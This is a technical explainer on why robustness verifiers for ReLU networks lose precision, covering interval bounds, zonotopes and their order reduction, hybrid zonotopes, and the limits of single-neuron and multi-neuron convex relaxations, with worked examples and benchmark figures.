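In a network with random weights and no biases, a ReLU halves the width of IBP boxes on average, as Shi, Wang and colleagues (2021) showed in *Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup*. Suppose a neuron has the interval [l, u] before the ReLU. Reversing the signs of its incoming weights gives [−u, −l], and both cases are equally likely. After the ReLU, the widths of these two intervals add up to u − l, so their average is half the original width. For example, [−1, 3] becomes [0, 3] and [−3, 1] becomes [0, 1]. The new widths are 3 and 1, which average 2, half the original width of 4.

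If a layer has n inputs and its weights have average absolute value m, the average width grows by a factor of nm/2 from one layer to the next. Shi and colleagues measured a factor of 9.58 with orthogonal weights and 576 inputs, which agrees with half of √(2n/π). With the uniform version of Xavier initialization, a common way to choose starting weights, the factor is √n/4, or 6 for a layer with 576 inputs and about 45 for one with 32,768.

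The true set also shrinks at a ReLU, though by less. For a given input, about half the hidden neurons of a random network output zero and stay at zero when the input changes slightly, while the other half pass their values through unchanged. Locally, the network therefore acts like a linear network with half as many hidden neurons, and halving n in √(π/(2n)) raises the tightness by a factor of √2. Mao and colleagues prove this factor for two layers as the width grows. In simulations, they found factors of 1.417 for a fully connected network and 1.423 for a convolutional one, compared with the predicted 1.414.

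With 500 hidden neurons, a ReLU thus raises the tightness from about 0.056 to 0.079, so the box is 13 times too wide instead of 18. This improvement hardly changes how fast the boxes grow with depth. Mao and colleagues also measured untrained convolutional networks of different sizes and found that tightness fell exponentially with depth, both with and without ReLUs.

Smaller weights can keep the boxes from growing, but they don't make them tighter relative to the true ranges. Shi and colleagues propose drawing the initial weights with standard deviation √(2π)/n, where n is the number of inputs to the layer, which keeps the average IBP width constant from layer to layer. In a layer with 576 inputs, these weights are almost ten times smaller than those from the Gaussian version of Xavier initialization. The smaller weights shrink the true ranges and the IBP ranges by the same factor, so their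 ratio stays the same. The true set can therefore shrink quickly with depth while the box width stays constant.

Wide boxes can also slow down exact verifiers. Tsay (2026), in *Relaxation-Informed Training of Neural Network Surrogate Models*, studies solvers that use IBP to decide which ReLUs are unstable and represent each of those by a binary variable. The widths multiply from layer to layer, so more intervals may include zero even when the neuron's true range does not. Each such neuron adds a binary variable and can double the number of cases. The widths also appear in the solver's constraints, so wider intervals give weaker bounds when the solver temporarily lets the binary variables take fractional values.

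### Tightness in trained networks

The formulas for random weights don't apply to trained networks, so the tightness of their boxes has to be measured. Finding the smallest output box of a ReLU network generally takes too much computation, so Mao and colleagues instead measure a local tightness at a single input. They record which ReLUs are on, delete the neurons that are off, and treat what remains as a linear network. The formula for linear networks then gives the ratio between the widths of the smallest box and the layer-by-layer box.

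This is exact if no ReLU switches on or off within the input region. Otherwise it is an approximation, and the small network shows how it can fail. Near the input (0.5, 0.2), both hidden neurons are on, and the local tightness is ½ for both outputs. Near (0.2, 0.5), only the first hidden neuron is on, so each input has only one path to each output and the local tightness is 1. Over the whole square, the actual tightness is ½ for y₁ and 1 for y₂.

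The regions in robustness tests are usually much smaller, relative to the network, than that square. Mao and colleagues note that typically only about 1% of the neurons are unstable. They also compared the local measure with exact values for three-layer networks. They computed the exact values by mixed-integer linear programming, which gives each unstable ReLU a yes-or-no variable.

For networks trained at ε = 0.05 on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1, the average relative error was below 0.5% up to that ε and reached 2.2% at ε = 0.1. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes, the error stayed below 0.3% for a network trained on adversarial examples. For an IBP-trained network, the local measure was about 1.2% too high. These errors are much smaller than the differences between training methods, but the exact computation was practical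 only for small networks.

Mao and colleagues then measured a four-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10 after different kinds of training. Adversarial training searches for altered images that the network gets wrong and trains on them, without computing boxes. IBP training penalizes wide output boxes and so favours weights whose paths agree in sign. At ε = 2/255, each colour value can change by at most 2 steps out of 255.

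| Training | ε | Tightness | Accuracy on unaltered images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 2/255 | 0.001 | 81.2% |
| IBP | 2/255 | 0.803 | 63.0% |
| Adversarial | 8/255 | 0.007 | 69.3% |
| IBP | 8/255 | 0.977 | 42.2% |

After adversarial training at ε = 2/255, the IBP box is roughly 1,000 times as wide as the smallest correct box. After IBP training, a network with the same layers has a box only about 1.25 times as wide as the smallest correct one, so depth alone doesn't determine how loose the box is. However, the IBP-trained network classifies far fewer images correctly.

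Training can even reverse the trend with depth. Mao and colleagues trained networks of 3 to 13 layers on CIFAR-10 with IBP. Tightness fell rapidly up to seven layers and then rose again. The share of training images that IBP could certify peaked at seven layers and then dropped, although the deeper networks could represent more functions. They attribute this to IBP training constraining the weights more strongly in deeper networks to keep the boxes tight. When they made a seven-layer network wider instead, tightness fell only gradually and the share of certified images kept rising, though by less each time.

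Low tightness rules out useful IBP bounds, but other verifiers may still succeed. *CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2024) compared networks from several training methods using MN-BAB, a much more precise verifier that splits the problem into cases. For small ε, the networks with the most provably correct classifications had tightness close to 0. Networks trained for larger ε had much higher tightness, and the least tight of these was not always the best.

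## If zonotopes pass through linear layers exactly, why do they still grow looser?

Unlike IBP, zonotopes lose no precision at linear layers, because positive and negative terms can still cancel. If a layer's inputs form a zonotope with centre c, generators g₁, …, g_p and noise symbols ε₁, …, ε_p, the linear step z ↦ Wz + b turns it into

(Wc + b) + ε₁Wg₁ + … + ε_p Wg_p.

A linear layer maps a zonotope to another zonotope with the same noise symbols, which contains exactly the points that the layer can produce. The verifier doesn't have to enclose the result in a larger set, so there is no wrapping. It takes absolute values only when it needs a neuron's range, which extends on either side of the centre by the sum of the absolute values of that neuron's coefficients.

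In the small network without its ReLUs, the inputs (ε₁, ε₂) become (ε₁ + ε₂, ε₁ − ε₂) and then (2ε₁, 2ε₂). The zonotope gives the exact range of both outputs, [−2, 2]. For a chain of random orthogonal layers, a zonotope gives the smallest possible box at any depth.

All the loss therefore comes from the ReLUs and from any simplification of the zonotope along the way.

### The ReLU step

A stable ReLU neuron causes no loss. If its input is never negative, its formula stays the same, and if its input is never positive, its output is zero. An unstable neuron, whose input range [l, u] has l < 0 < u, does cause loss because ReLU bends at zero, and a formula that is linear in the noise symbols can't represent that bend exactly.

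The usual solution comes from DeepZ, a verifier that Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification*. It encloses the bent graph in a parallelogram:

1. Draw the line from (l, 0) to (u, u). Its slope is λ = u/(u − l), and the ReLU never rises above it.
2. Draw the parallel line through the origin, y = λx. The ReLU never falls below it, because λ is between 0 and 1.
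3. Use the line halfway between them as the new formula, and add a new noise symbol that moves the output up or down as far as the two lines.

The vertical gap between the lines is −λl. Half of this is μ = −ul/(2(u − l)), so the output formula is

y = λx + μ + με_new.

Here x stands for the neuron's old formula, so the output still depends on the earlier noise symbols, with their coefficients multiplied by λ. The new symbol covers the error of replacing a bent line with a straight one.

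The parallelogram is u − l wide and −ul/(u − l) high, so its area is u·|l|. All of it is excess, since the true graph is only two line segments. The smallest convex set containing the graph is a triangle with half the area, but a zonotope can't be a triangle. For the range [−2, 2], the parallelogram has area 4 and the triangle has area 2.

Singh and colleagues show that this slope gives the smallest area of any parallelogram of this kind. A slope of 0 is equivalent to IBP's treatment and gives a rectangle of area u(u − l). The output range is then exactly [0, u], but the output no longer depends on the input. DeepZ's slope preserves some of that dependence, but the output range becomes [λl, u], which includes negative numbers that a ReLU can't produce. For example, an input range of [−2, 2] gives an output range of [−1, 2]. Minimizing the area at each neuron also doesn't guarantee the tightest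 bounds at the end of the network. Minimizing the volume of the whole zonotope would consider all the neurons together, but Singh and colleagues judged that it would take too much computation.

### Zonotope bounds for the small network

With the ReLUs restored, both hidden neurons have the input range [−2, 2], so λ and μ are both ½. The hidden values become

h₁ = ½ + ½ε₁ + ½ε₂ + ½ε₃,

h₂ = ½ + ½ε₁ − ½ε₂ + ½ε₄.

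This zonotope is an octagon with area 7. The exact triangle has area 2 and the IBP square has area 4, so by area the zonotope is the loosest of the three. The second layer then computes

y₁ = h₁ + h₂ = 1 + ε₁ + ½ε₃ + ½ε₄,

y₂ = h₁ − h₂ = ε₂ + ½ε₃ − ½ε₄.

So y₁ lies in [−1, 3] and y₂ in [−2, 2]. The range for y₁ is as wide as IBP's [0, 4] but shifted down by 1. Its upper bound is therefore tighter, but unlike IBP's range, it doesn't rule out negative values.

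The excess in y₁ is a dependency problem. Since ReLU(a) = (a + |a|)/2, the true values of ε₃ and ε₄ are |a| − 1 and |b| − 1. Both depend on the inputs, but the zonotope lets them vary freely. To reach y₁ = 3, |a| and |b| would both have to be 2, but their sum is never more than 2. y₁ = −1 would require a = b = 0, which happens only when both inputs are 0, but it would also require ε₁ = −1, which means x₁ = −1.

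If the verifier cuts the network at h and passes on only a box around the zonotope, the bounds are worse. Each hidden value has the range [−1, 2], so y₁ lies in [−2, 4] and y₂ in [−3, 3]. Both ranges are wider than IBP's, because the box keeps the negative values that DeepZ's slope introduces but loses the dependence that the slope was meant to preserve.

| Hidden set used for the second layer | y₁ | y₂ |
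|---|---|---|
| Exact triangle | [0, 2] | [−2, 2] |
| IBP box | [0, 4] | [−2, 2] |
| Zonotope | [−1, 3] | [−2, 2] |
| Box around the zonotope | [−2, 4] | [−3, 3] |

Zonotopes do better when fewer neurons are unstable. Athavale, Teuber and colleagues (2026), in *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs*, use the same first layer with inputs between 0 and 1 and a single output, h₁ + h₂. The first neuron's input is now never negative, so only the second neuron needs a new symbol. DeepZ's formula puts the output in [0, 2.5], compared with an exact range of [0, 2] and an IBP range of [0, 3]. (Their worked example arrives at [0, 3] for the zonotope because it uses a shift of ½ where the formula gives ¼.)

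### How the excess spreads to later layers

Later linear layers treat a new noise symbol like any other. If one neuron's symbol reaches an output along several paths, the contributions from those paths can cancel, which is an advantage over IBP. But different neurons have different symbols, and the verifier adds the absolute values of their coefficients. If 100 unstable neurons each contribute an error of up to 0.01 to an output, the computed range extends by 1 in each direction, even if no input produces all 100 worst-case errors at once.

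The wider ranges then make later ReLU steps less precise. The new symbol's coefficient μ is at most an eighth of the width of the neuron's input range, and reaches this maximum when the range is centred on zero. As with IBP, a wider range can also make a stable neuron look unstable.

This happens in the small network if we apply another ReLU to y₁. The true value of y₁ is never negative, so this ReLU changes nothing. But the zonotope's range for y₁ is [−1, 3], so DeepZ uses a slope of ¾ and adds a fifth noise symbol with coefficient ⅜, which introduces error at a neuron it could have handled exactly.

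IBP's range for y₁, [0, 4], shows that the neuron is stable. A verifier can compute both ranges and intersect them. Each contains every true value, so their intersection, here [0, 3], does too. The verifier then leaves the formula for y₁ unchanged. If a neuron remains unstable, the narrower range still gives a smaller parallelogram. The intersected set is usually not a zonotope, so the verifier stores the bounds separately from the formulas. *Automated Verification of Soundness of DNN Certifiers* (2025) specifies DeepZ this way, with a lower bound, an upper bound and a zonotope formula for each neuron. RefineZono, a later verifier described in *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (2021), also stores bounds and formulas, and gives the bounds to an exact solver if the zonotope analysis is inconclusive.

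In the 2018 experiments, larger input regions led to fewer proofs and longer running times. On a digit classifier with 34,688 hidden neurons, DeepZ proved robustness for 97% of test images when each pixel could change by up to 0.1, taking 5 seconds on average. With changes of up to 0.3, it proved 37% and took 17 seconds. Some of the unproved images may have been vulnerable, so the drop may not all be due to looseness. The running time increases because a larger region makes more neurons unstable, and each unstable neuron adds a noise symbol.

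### Too many generators

Each unstable neuron adds one generator, and none disappears on its own. A layer with 10,000 neurons and 2,000 noise symbols needs 20 million coefficients, while a box for the same layer needs 20,000 numbers.

For many networks, this amount of computation is manageable. In an experiment by Das and colleagues with 750,000 queries on a digit classifier, DeepZ took about 18% longer than boxes, while DeepPoly, which bounds each neuron above and below by linear functions, took eight times as long as DeepZ. Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026) report in *Fast and Scalable Abstract Interpretation for Deep Neural Networks* that their system, Scepter, runs DeepZ 522 times as fast as an older implementation on ordinary processors. Scepter computes the same bounds as the general version, so the analysis is faster but the bounds are just as loose.

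When there are still too many generators, the verifier can replace the zonotope with a larger one that has fewer. This is called order reduction, where the order is the number of generators divided by the number of dimensions. Kopetzki, Schürmann and Althoff (2017) compare the main techniques in *Methods for Order Reduction of Zonotopes*. The standard one, due to Antoine Girard, works as follows:

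1. Give each generator a score, equal to the sum of its absolute entries minus the largest of them. A generator parallel to an axis scores 0, since enclosing it in a box adds nothing.
2. Keep the generators with the highest scores.
3. Enclose all the others together in a box. The box's radius in each coordinate is the sum of their absolute entries there.

The box adds one generator per dimension, so an n-dimensional zonotope reduced to order ρ can keep (ρ − 1)n of its original generators.

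Other methods orient the box differently. One uses principal component analysis (PCA) to find the generators' main directions and aligns the box with them. Another replaces the surplus generators by lengthening n of the existing ones enough to cover them.

Kopetzki and colleagues tested the methods on random zonotopes. In six dimensions, reducing twelve generators to six with Girard's box enlarged the set by an average factor of 2.1 per dimension, or almost 90 times in volume. The factor was 1.7 with PCA and 1.26 with an exhaustive search for the best generators to lengthen. But the search took more than nine minutes on average when the zonotopes had 36 generators. Only the box and PCA were practical from about 20 dimensions upwards, and hidden layers often have hundreds or thousands of neurons. In 60 dimensions, PCA's result was only 2% to 8% smaller per dimension than the box.

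### Why reduction at a cut brings wrapping back

Cutting the network into parts adds no loss if the verifier passes all the generators to the later part. The loss comes from replacing the zonotope with a larger one that has fewer generators, which is done to make the interface smaller.

The hidden zonotope in the small network has centre (½, ½) and four generators, (½, ½), (½, −½), (½, 0) and (0, ½). If the interface allows only two generators, Girard's method has to replace all four with a box, whose generators are (3/2, 0) and (0, 3/2). This is the box from the table, which gives y₁ in [−2, 4] and y₂ in [−3, 3].

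Absorption does better here. The last two generators are combinations of the first two:

- (½, 0) = ½(½, ½) + ½(½, −½)
- (0, ½) = ½(½, ½) − ½(½, −½)

Doubling the first two generators to (1, 1) and (1, −1) therefore covers all four. The second layer turns these into (2, 0) and (0, 2), so y₁ lies in [−1, 3] and y₂ in [−2, 2], the same as before the reduction. However, each hidden value now ranges over [−1.5, 2.5], which is wider than the box's [−1, 2]. If the second layer had used h₁ and h₂ separately instead of adding and subtracting them, the box would have given tighter bounds.

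The best reduction therefore depends on the next layer's weights. *RAZeR* (Krsmanović, Ladner and Finkbeiner, 2026) uses those weights to choose between boxing and absorption for each generator. It defines the wrapping cost of boxing a generator g before a linear map M as the sum of the entries of |M||g| minus the sum of the entries of |Mg|. This is the comparison that explained IBP's loss, applied to one generator. In the small network, (½, ½) and (½, −½) each have a wrapping cost of 1, and the other two generators have a wrapping cost of 0. The total, 2, is the amount boxing adds to the combined radius of y₁ and y₂.

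Krsmanović and colleagues tested their method on eleven nonlinear dynamical systems. It gave tighter sets than the best of four standard methods in almost all cases and took about 10% longer on average. It did worse on two groups of benchmarks, where it predicted the next map poorly. They didn't test it on neural networks. In a network, the next weights are known exactly, but a ReLU follows them, and a supplier who doesn't have the other company's network can't calculate the cost function.

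*Orthogonal Transformations for Efficient Data-Driven Reachability Analysis* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) also adapts the reduction to the system. It rotates the coordinates before using Girard's method and then rotates them back. In the paper's experiments, this reduced the volume by an order of magnitude or more with a similar number of generators.

Such methods reduce the loss at each step, but the losses can still build up. Girard and Le Guernic (2008) warn in *Efficient Reachability Analysis for Linear Systems using Support Functions* that simplifying the set at every step is subject to the wrapping effect.

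Boxing only some of the generators can still loosen the bounds substantially in a wide layer. Suppose a layer has 100 neurons, the next one has random orthogonal weights, and the generators point in random directions. If we box the generators that make up a tenth of each neuron's range, that tenth becomes about 8 times as wide after the next layer as it would without boxing. The whole range becomes 0.9 + 0.8 = 1.7 times as wide. Further linear layers add no more excess because they carry the box's generators exactly, but each similar reduction would multiply the width by 1.7 again. Ten such reductions would make the range about 200 times too wide.

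Kühn's cascade would slow this growth, but its guarantee holds only if the new errors stay bounded, and the errors that ReLUs add grow with the ranges of the neurons.

### Constrained and polynomial zonotopes

Several generalizations of zonotopes avoid part of the loss at the ReLU. A constrained zonotope adds linear equations that the noise symbols must satisfy. With enough symbols and equations, it can represent any polytope, and the intersection of two constrained zonotopes is also a constrained zonotope. A verifier can therefore cut DeepZ's parallelogram down to the triangle, which removes half the excess area at each unstable neuron. For the small network, this gives y₁ in [0, 3], the same range as intersecting the zonotope and IBP ranges.

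The equations increase the computation needed to use the set. Adding up absolute values no longer gives a neuron's exact range, so the verifier has to solve a linear program instead. Reduction also becomes harder because it must handle equations as well as generators. Rego and Silvestre note in *A Novel and Efficient Order Reduction* that when a program has to track a moving system in real time, the computation required for reduction itself limits how many generators and constraints the program can keep.

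Polynomial zonotopes allow products and powers of the noise symbols, so they can have curved boundaries and needn't be convex. This lets a verifier approximate the ReLU by a curve. On [−2, 2], the quadratic x/2 + x²/4 + ⅛ is never more than ⅛ away from the ReLU, whereas the best straight line is up to ½ away. Using this quadratic for both neurons in the small network gives

y₁ = x₁ + (x₁² + x₂²)/2 + ¼ + ⅛ε₃ + ⅛ε₄.

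The range of this formula is [−0.5, 2.5], so it removes half the excess of the ordinary zonotope. But the same quadratic gives y₂ the range [−2.25, 2.25], slightly worse than before. Finding such ranges is also harder because it requires optimizing a polynomial. Bounding x₁ and x₁² separately is quicker, but it puts the lower end of y₁ back at −1, which is another dependency problem. The number of terms can also grow quickly. Squaring a formula with 784 noise symbols, one for each pixel of a small digit image, can produce more than 300,000 products.

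### Hybrid zonotopes

A hybrid zonotope is a constrained zonotope with additional symbols that can only be −1 or 1. Each binary symbol can select one of the two straight pieces of a ReLU, so the set can follow the bend exactly. *Provably-Safe Neural Network Training Using Hybrid Zonotope Reachability Analysis* (2025) gives a construction for a whole network that combines the input set with the graph of every hidden layer's ReLUs, then adds equations that connect each layer's output to the next layer's input. If the input set is a hybrid zonotope, the exact output set is one too. For the small network, two binary symbols are enough to distinguish the four quarters of the diamond, and y₁ gets its exact range, [0, 2].

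The size of this exact representation grows only in proportion to the number of neurons, but most of the computation is left until the verifier computes a bound. Finding the largest value of an output means solving a mixed-integer program over the 2ᵏ combinations of k binary symbols.

*Efficient Reachability Analysis for Convolutional Neural Networks Using Hybrid Zonotopes* (Zhang and Xu, 2025) reduces this work by using a binary symbol only when a neuron's range extends a similar distance on both sides of zero, and the triangle otherwise. An adjustable threshold sets how similar the two distances must be. The method also deletes neurons that have little influence on the next layer and adds an interval there to cover the error. On an image classifier with 62,464 neurons, this left fewer than 4,000, and computing the set took about 3 seconds on average. The deletion is a small IBP step, because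 the interval ignores how the deleted neurons depend on the others.

They compared their method with α-CROWN, a leading verifier based on linear bounds, on 1,000 images of digits whose bright pixels could be darkened. For the smallest disturbance, both methods proved the same share of images robust. For the largest, on the bigger of two networks, hybrid zonotopes proved 68.8% robust at 3.6 seconds per image, and α-CROWN proved 66.7% at 0.66 seconds per image. The extra precision added few proofs in this test.

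At a cut, a hybrid zonotope can pass the exact hidden set to the later part, but it keeps the binary symbols of the earlier part, so the final search is as large as it would have been without the cut. One way to avoid this larger search is to let the binary symbols take any value between −1 and 1, which leaves an ordinary constrained zonotope. In *Sharp Hybrid Zonotopes*, Glunt, Robbins and colleagues (2025) call a representation sharp if this relaxation gives exactly the convex hull of the original set. They show how to make a representation sharp by adding variables and constraints, and apply the technique to a set defined by a ReLU network.

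Making each neuron's representation sharp isn't enough. In the small network, relaxing the binary symbols would then leave one triangle per neuron, and y₁ would again lie in [0, 3]. A sharp representation of the whole hidden set would relax to the exact triangle of hidden values and put y₁ in [0, 2].

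## Would the tightest possible polytope at every cut solve the problem?

In the small network, passing the tightest polytope across the cut removes the loss completely. In general, some loss remains however much computation the verifier uses, because polytopes are convex and the reachable sets at the hidden layers of ReLU networks often aren't.

### The triangle relaxation

The simplest polytope method treats each unstable ReLU separately. If a neuron's input a ranges over [l, u], with l < 0 < u, the triangle relaxation replaces h = ReLU(a) with three inequalities:

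h ≥ 0, h ≥ a, h ≤ u(a − l)/(u − l).

Together they describe the same triangle that a constrained zonotope can use. The verifier keeps linear layers as exact equations and uses linear programming to find each output's minimum and maximum.

In the small network, a = x₁ + x₂ and b = x₁ − x₂ both range over [−2, 2], so h₁ ≤ a/2 + 1 and h₂ ≤ b/2 + 1. Adding these gives y₁ ≤ x₁ + 2, which is at most 3. Since h₁ and h₂ are never negative, y₁ lies in [0, 3], and the range for y₂ is exact, [−2, 2]. The hidden values that the inequalities allow form a pentagon, which is the IBP square with the corner at (2, 2) cut off along the line h₁ + h₂ = 3. Its area is 3.5, compared with 4 for the square and 2 for the exact triangle.

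A verifier can store such polytopes as star sets, which are zonotopes with linear inequalities on their noise symbols. A linear layer changes the centre and generators but not the inequalities. At an unstable ReLU, the verifier can add a new noise symbol with the three triangle inequalities, or split the star into one part with a ≥ 0 and another with a ≤ 0. Splitting is exact, but k unstable neurons can produce 2ᵏ stars.

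Finding a neuron's exact range in a star set requires solving two linear programs. Tran, Bak and colleagues (2020) estimate in *Verification of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using ImageStars* that, at 0.01 seconds per program, a layer of 224 × 224 × 32 values would take about 10 hours. They therefore use quick estimates first and solve linear programs only for the cases those estimates leave unclear.

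Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, tested how good the triangle relaxation can be when computing time hardly matters. They solved the linear programs for every neuron on a cluster of 1,000 machines, and their experiments took more than 22 years of processor time. The table shows results for digit classifiers with two hidden layers of 100 neurons. An image counts as vulnerable if the network already misclassifies it or would do so after some permitted change. The exact solver sometimes ran out of time, so the true share of vulnerable images is known only as a range.

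| Training | ε | Vulnerable images | Images not proved robust by the triangle relaxation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.02 | 10.2–13.5% | 26.4% |
| Adversarial | 0.1 | 16.3–34.4% | 61.6% |
| For easy verification | 0.1 | 14.5% | 17.2% |

For the first two networks, the relaxation failed to verify many images that are in fact robust. It failed on few such images for the third, which was trained with a similar relaxation.

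### Relaxing several neurons together

Since ReLU(a) = (a + |a|)/2, the exact sum of the hidden values in the small network is

h₁ + h₂ = (a + b)/2 + (|a| + |b|)/2.

Like the zonotope, the triangle relaxation bounds each neuron's error separately, so it does not use the joint limit |a| + |b| ≤ 2. Adding this limit gives h₁ + h₂ ≤ (a + b)/2 + 1 = x₁ + 1, so y₁ is at most 2, which is its exact maximum.

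Singh, Ganvir and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond the Single Neuron Convex Barrier for Neural Network Certification*, derive this inequality for the same first layer. Their method, k-ReLU, finds such inequalities for groups of k neurons:

1. Bound every sum of the group's inputs with coefficients −1, 0 or 1. This gives 3ᵏ − 1 inequalities, which enclose the possible inputs in a polytope.
2. Split that polytope into up to 2ᵏ pieces, one for each combination of active and inactive ReLUs. On each piece, the ReLUs are linear.
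3. Compute the convex hull of all the pieces, including both inputs and outputs, and add its inequalities to the linear program.

They tested this on a digit classifier with nine layers of 200 neurons. Treating neurons in groups of two instead of separately made the volume of the output box almost 9 million times smaller, and groups of three made it 1.5 billion times smaller. These reductions correspond to average factors of about 5 and 8 for each of the ten outputs.

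The computation needed grows quickly with group size. *PRIMA* (Müller, Makarchuk and colleagues, 2021) replaces the exact hull of each group, typically three to five neurons, with a slightly larger polytope that can be computed in polynomial time. A layer of 100 neurons has 161,700 possible groups of three, so *PRIMA* uses only a selection of overlapping groups. On ReLU networks, it verified up to 14% more images than earlier methods.

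Adding more inequalities can also make a verifier solve fewer queries, because it runs out of time. Shmuel and Katz (2026), in *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, ran 344 robustness queries with a limit of just under four hours each. Bounding neurons separately solved 202 of them. Adding joint inequalities for nearly all unstable neurons solved 94, while adding them for two or three selected neurons at a time solved 301. On one network, though, covering nearly all unstable neurons solved all 36 queries, and the selective method solved 29.

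Some of this precision is available without grouping neurons. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) tightens the relaxation of a single neuron by using its separate inputs as well as their weighted sum. In the small network, ReLU(x₁ + x₂) is at most 1 + x₂, and ReLU(x₁ − x₂) is at most 1 − x₂. Adding these inequalities gives y₁ ≤ 2 again.

### The exact hull

The tightest polytope for a hidden layer is the convex hull of its reachable set. In the small network the reachable set is already a triangle, so the hull adds no points and the computed range of y₁ is exact, [0, 2].

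The hull also causes no loss if only linear layers follow the cut. Every point of the hull is a weighted average of reachable points, so a linear function's value there lies between its lowest and highest values at those points. Boxes lose precision at linear layers too. With the exact hull, loss requires both a non-convex hidden set and a ReLU after the cut.

Computing the hull is practical only for very small layers. Singh and colleagues explain that it requires combining up to 2ⁿ pieces for n unstable neurons, and that the computation for each piece can take exponential time. With 100 unstable neurons, there could be about 10³⁰ pieces.

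### A triangle with two spikes

Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024), in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, show that even the exact hull can be too loose. Their example has the same input square as the small network, [−1, 1]², but a different first layer:

u₁ = ReLU(−x₁ − 1.5x₂ − 0.5),

u₂ = ReLU(−x₁ + 1.5x₂ − 0.5).

Before the ReLUs, the values form a tilted rectangle with two of its corners at (2, −1) and (−1, 2). The edge between these corners lies on the line where the two values add up to 1, so the part of the rectangle where both values are positive is the small triangle with corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). The ReLUs leave this triangle unchanged and flatten the rest of the rectangle onto the axes, as far as (2, 0) and (0, 2). The hidden set is therefore the triangle plus two line segments, one along each axis from 1 to 2.

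The rest of the network computes

y = |u₁ − 1| + |u₂ − 1|,

using four ReLUs, since |t| = ReLU(t) + ReLU(−t). On the triangle, y equals 2 − u₁ − u₂, which is at least 1. On the horizontal spike, y equals u₁, which is also at least 1, and the vertical spike is the same with u₂. So the true minimum is 1.

The hull of this set is the triangle with corners (0, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 2). It contains (1, 1), the midpoint between the tips of the spikes, and y = 0 there. No permitted input produces this point. The inputs (−1, −1) and (−1, 1) lead to the two tips, but the input halfway between them, (−1, 0), leads to (½, ½). A verifier that passes the hull on therefore can't prove any lower bound on y above 0.

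This is the same large triangle as in the small network, but there every point in it was reachable, and here the reachable points cover only a quarter of its area. Because the interface set is identical in both cases, an analysis of the later part can't rule out (1, 1). In this example, if the verifier analyses the later part exactly, the hull and a box both give y the range [0, 2], while the true range is [1, 2].

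### Why constraints on single layers can't do better

A verifier could try to avoid the problem by solving one linear program for all the layers instead of cutting the network. This doesn't help if the program is a layer-wise relaxation, where each constraint involves only one layer's input and output. The triangle relaxation and joint relaxations of neurons in the same layer are both layer-wise.

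Mao and colleagues prove the following lemma. Divide a network at any hidden layer into an earlier part N₁ and a later part N₂, and let H be the convex hull of N₁'s reachable set. Then

*the output range from any layer-wise relaxation contains every value that N₂ takes on H.*

The proof has three steps:

1. The constraints on the earlier layers and those on the later layers have only the hidden values at the dividing point in common. The later constraints have to be sound for every hidden value that the earlier ones allow, so they can't exclude any of them.
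2. The hidden values that the earlier constraints allow form a convex set containing every reachable value. This set therefore contains H.
3. For each hidden value in H, the later constraints must allow the output that N₂ actually computes from it. The linear program's output range therefore includes that output.

A layer-wise relaxation of the whole network is therefore never tighter than passing the exact hull across a cut and analysing the later part exactly. This holds for every hidden layer, whether or not the verifier cuts the network there. It also holds for verifiers that trace linear bounds back to the input, because Salman and colleagues show that such verifiers approximately solve a layer-wise relaxation.

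### How large the error can be

An even smaller network shows that the error has no upper limit. It takes one input, x, between −1 and 1, computes ReLU(x) twice and subtracts one copy from the other, so its output is always 0.

If both copies are in the same layer, the triangle relaxation gives the range [−½, ½], because at x = 0 it allows each copy to be anywhere from 0 to ½. A joint relaxation of the two neurons gives exactly 0.

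Now suppose the network computes one copy before the cut and the other after it. It then has to pass on both x and ReLU(x). It can carry x through a ReLU layer as x + 1, which is never negative. The possible pairs (x, ReLU(x)) form a bent line from (−1, 0) through (0, 0) to (1, 1), and the hull of this line contains the midpoint of its ends, (0, ½). At that point the early copy is ½ and the later copy is ReLU(0) = 0, so the difference is ½. By the lemma, every layer-wise relaxation has an upper bound of at least ½. If the last layer multiplies the difference by a million, the true output is still always 0, but the bound is at least 500,000.

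Mao and colleagues prove in general that, for any input polytope with more than one point and any number T, some ReLU network has a true minimum at least T above the lower bound from every layer-wise relaxation. The same is true of upper bounds. Their construction also passes x + 1 and ReLU(x) across the cut, so a single unstable neuron before the cut is enough. They prove separately that the computed range can be wider than the true one by any factor, so the result doesn't depend on the scale of the outputs. They formalized all their proofs in Lean.

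Constraints that span several layers can remove this error. A relaxation that covers all the layers at once, using the hull of all input-output pairs, is always exact. But Mao and colleagues show that no smaller fixed fraction of the layers is enough. Their proof takes a network where the error occurs and inserts identity layers, which pass their inputs on unchanged, between its two parts. For example, suppose each constraint can span 90% of the layers and the original network has 9. Adding 91 identity layers in the middle brings the total to 100, so a constraint can span only 90 layers and can't connect the original parts directly. The bounds are then no better than if the verifier had passed only the hull between the two parts.

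### Worst cases and ordinary networks

The theorem establishes that every such relaxation does badly on some networks, but not how common those networks are. Some of the constructions are artificial, since a verifier could delete identity layers before it starts. The spiked triangle is less artificial because it needs only two hidden neurons with ordinary weights, followed by a function that is smallest at an unreachable point.

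No one can compute the exact hull for a large trained network, so no one can measure directly how much it loses. The experiments with groups of neurons suggest that practical methods are still much looser than the hull. In the nine-layer network, going from groups of two to groups of three made the output box another 170 times smaller by volume. Better polytopes are still worth having for such a network, even though they can't guarantee an exact answer.

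### Adding neurons

Mao and colleagues also give two ways to make the tightest layer-wise relaxation exact. One is to add ReLU neurons that don't change what the network computes on the permitted inputs. If an output y has true minimum m and maximum M, the added layers compute

m + ReLU(y − m) − ReLU(y − M).

This formula leaves values between m and M unchanged and clips all others to that range. A joint relaxation of the two new neurons keeps their difference between 0 and M − m, so the final bounds are exactly m and M. In the spiked example, m = 1 and M = 2, so the clipping raises the lower bound from 0 to 1.

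The construction adds only two neurons per output, but choosing them requires knowing m and M, which are the values the verifier is supposed to compute. It therefore isn't a practical verification method.

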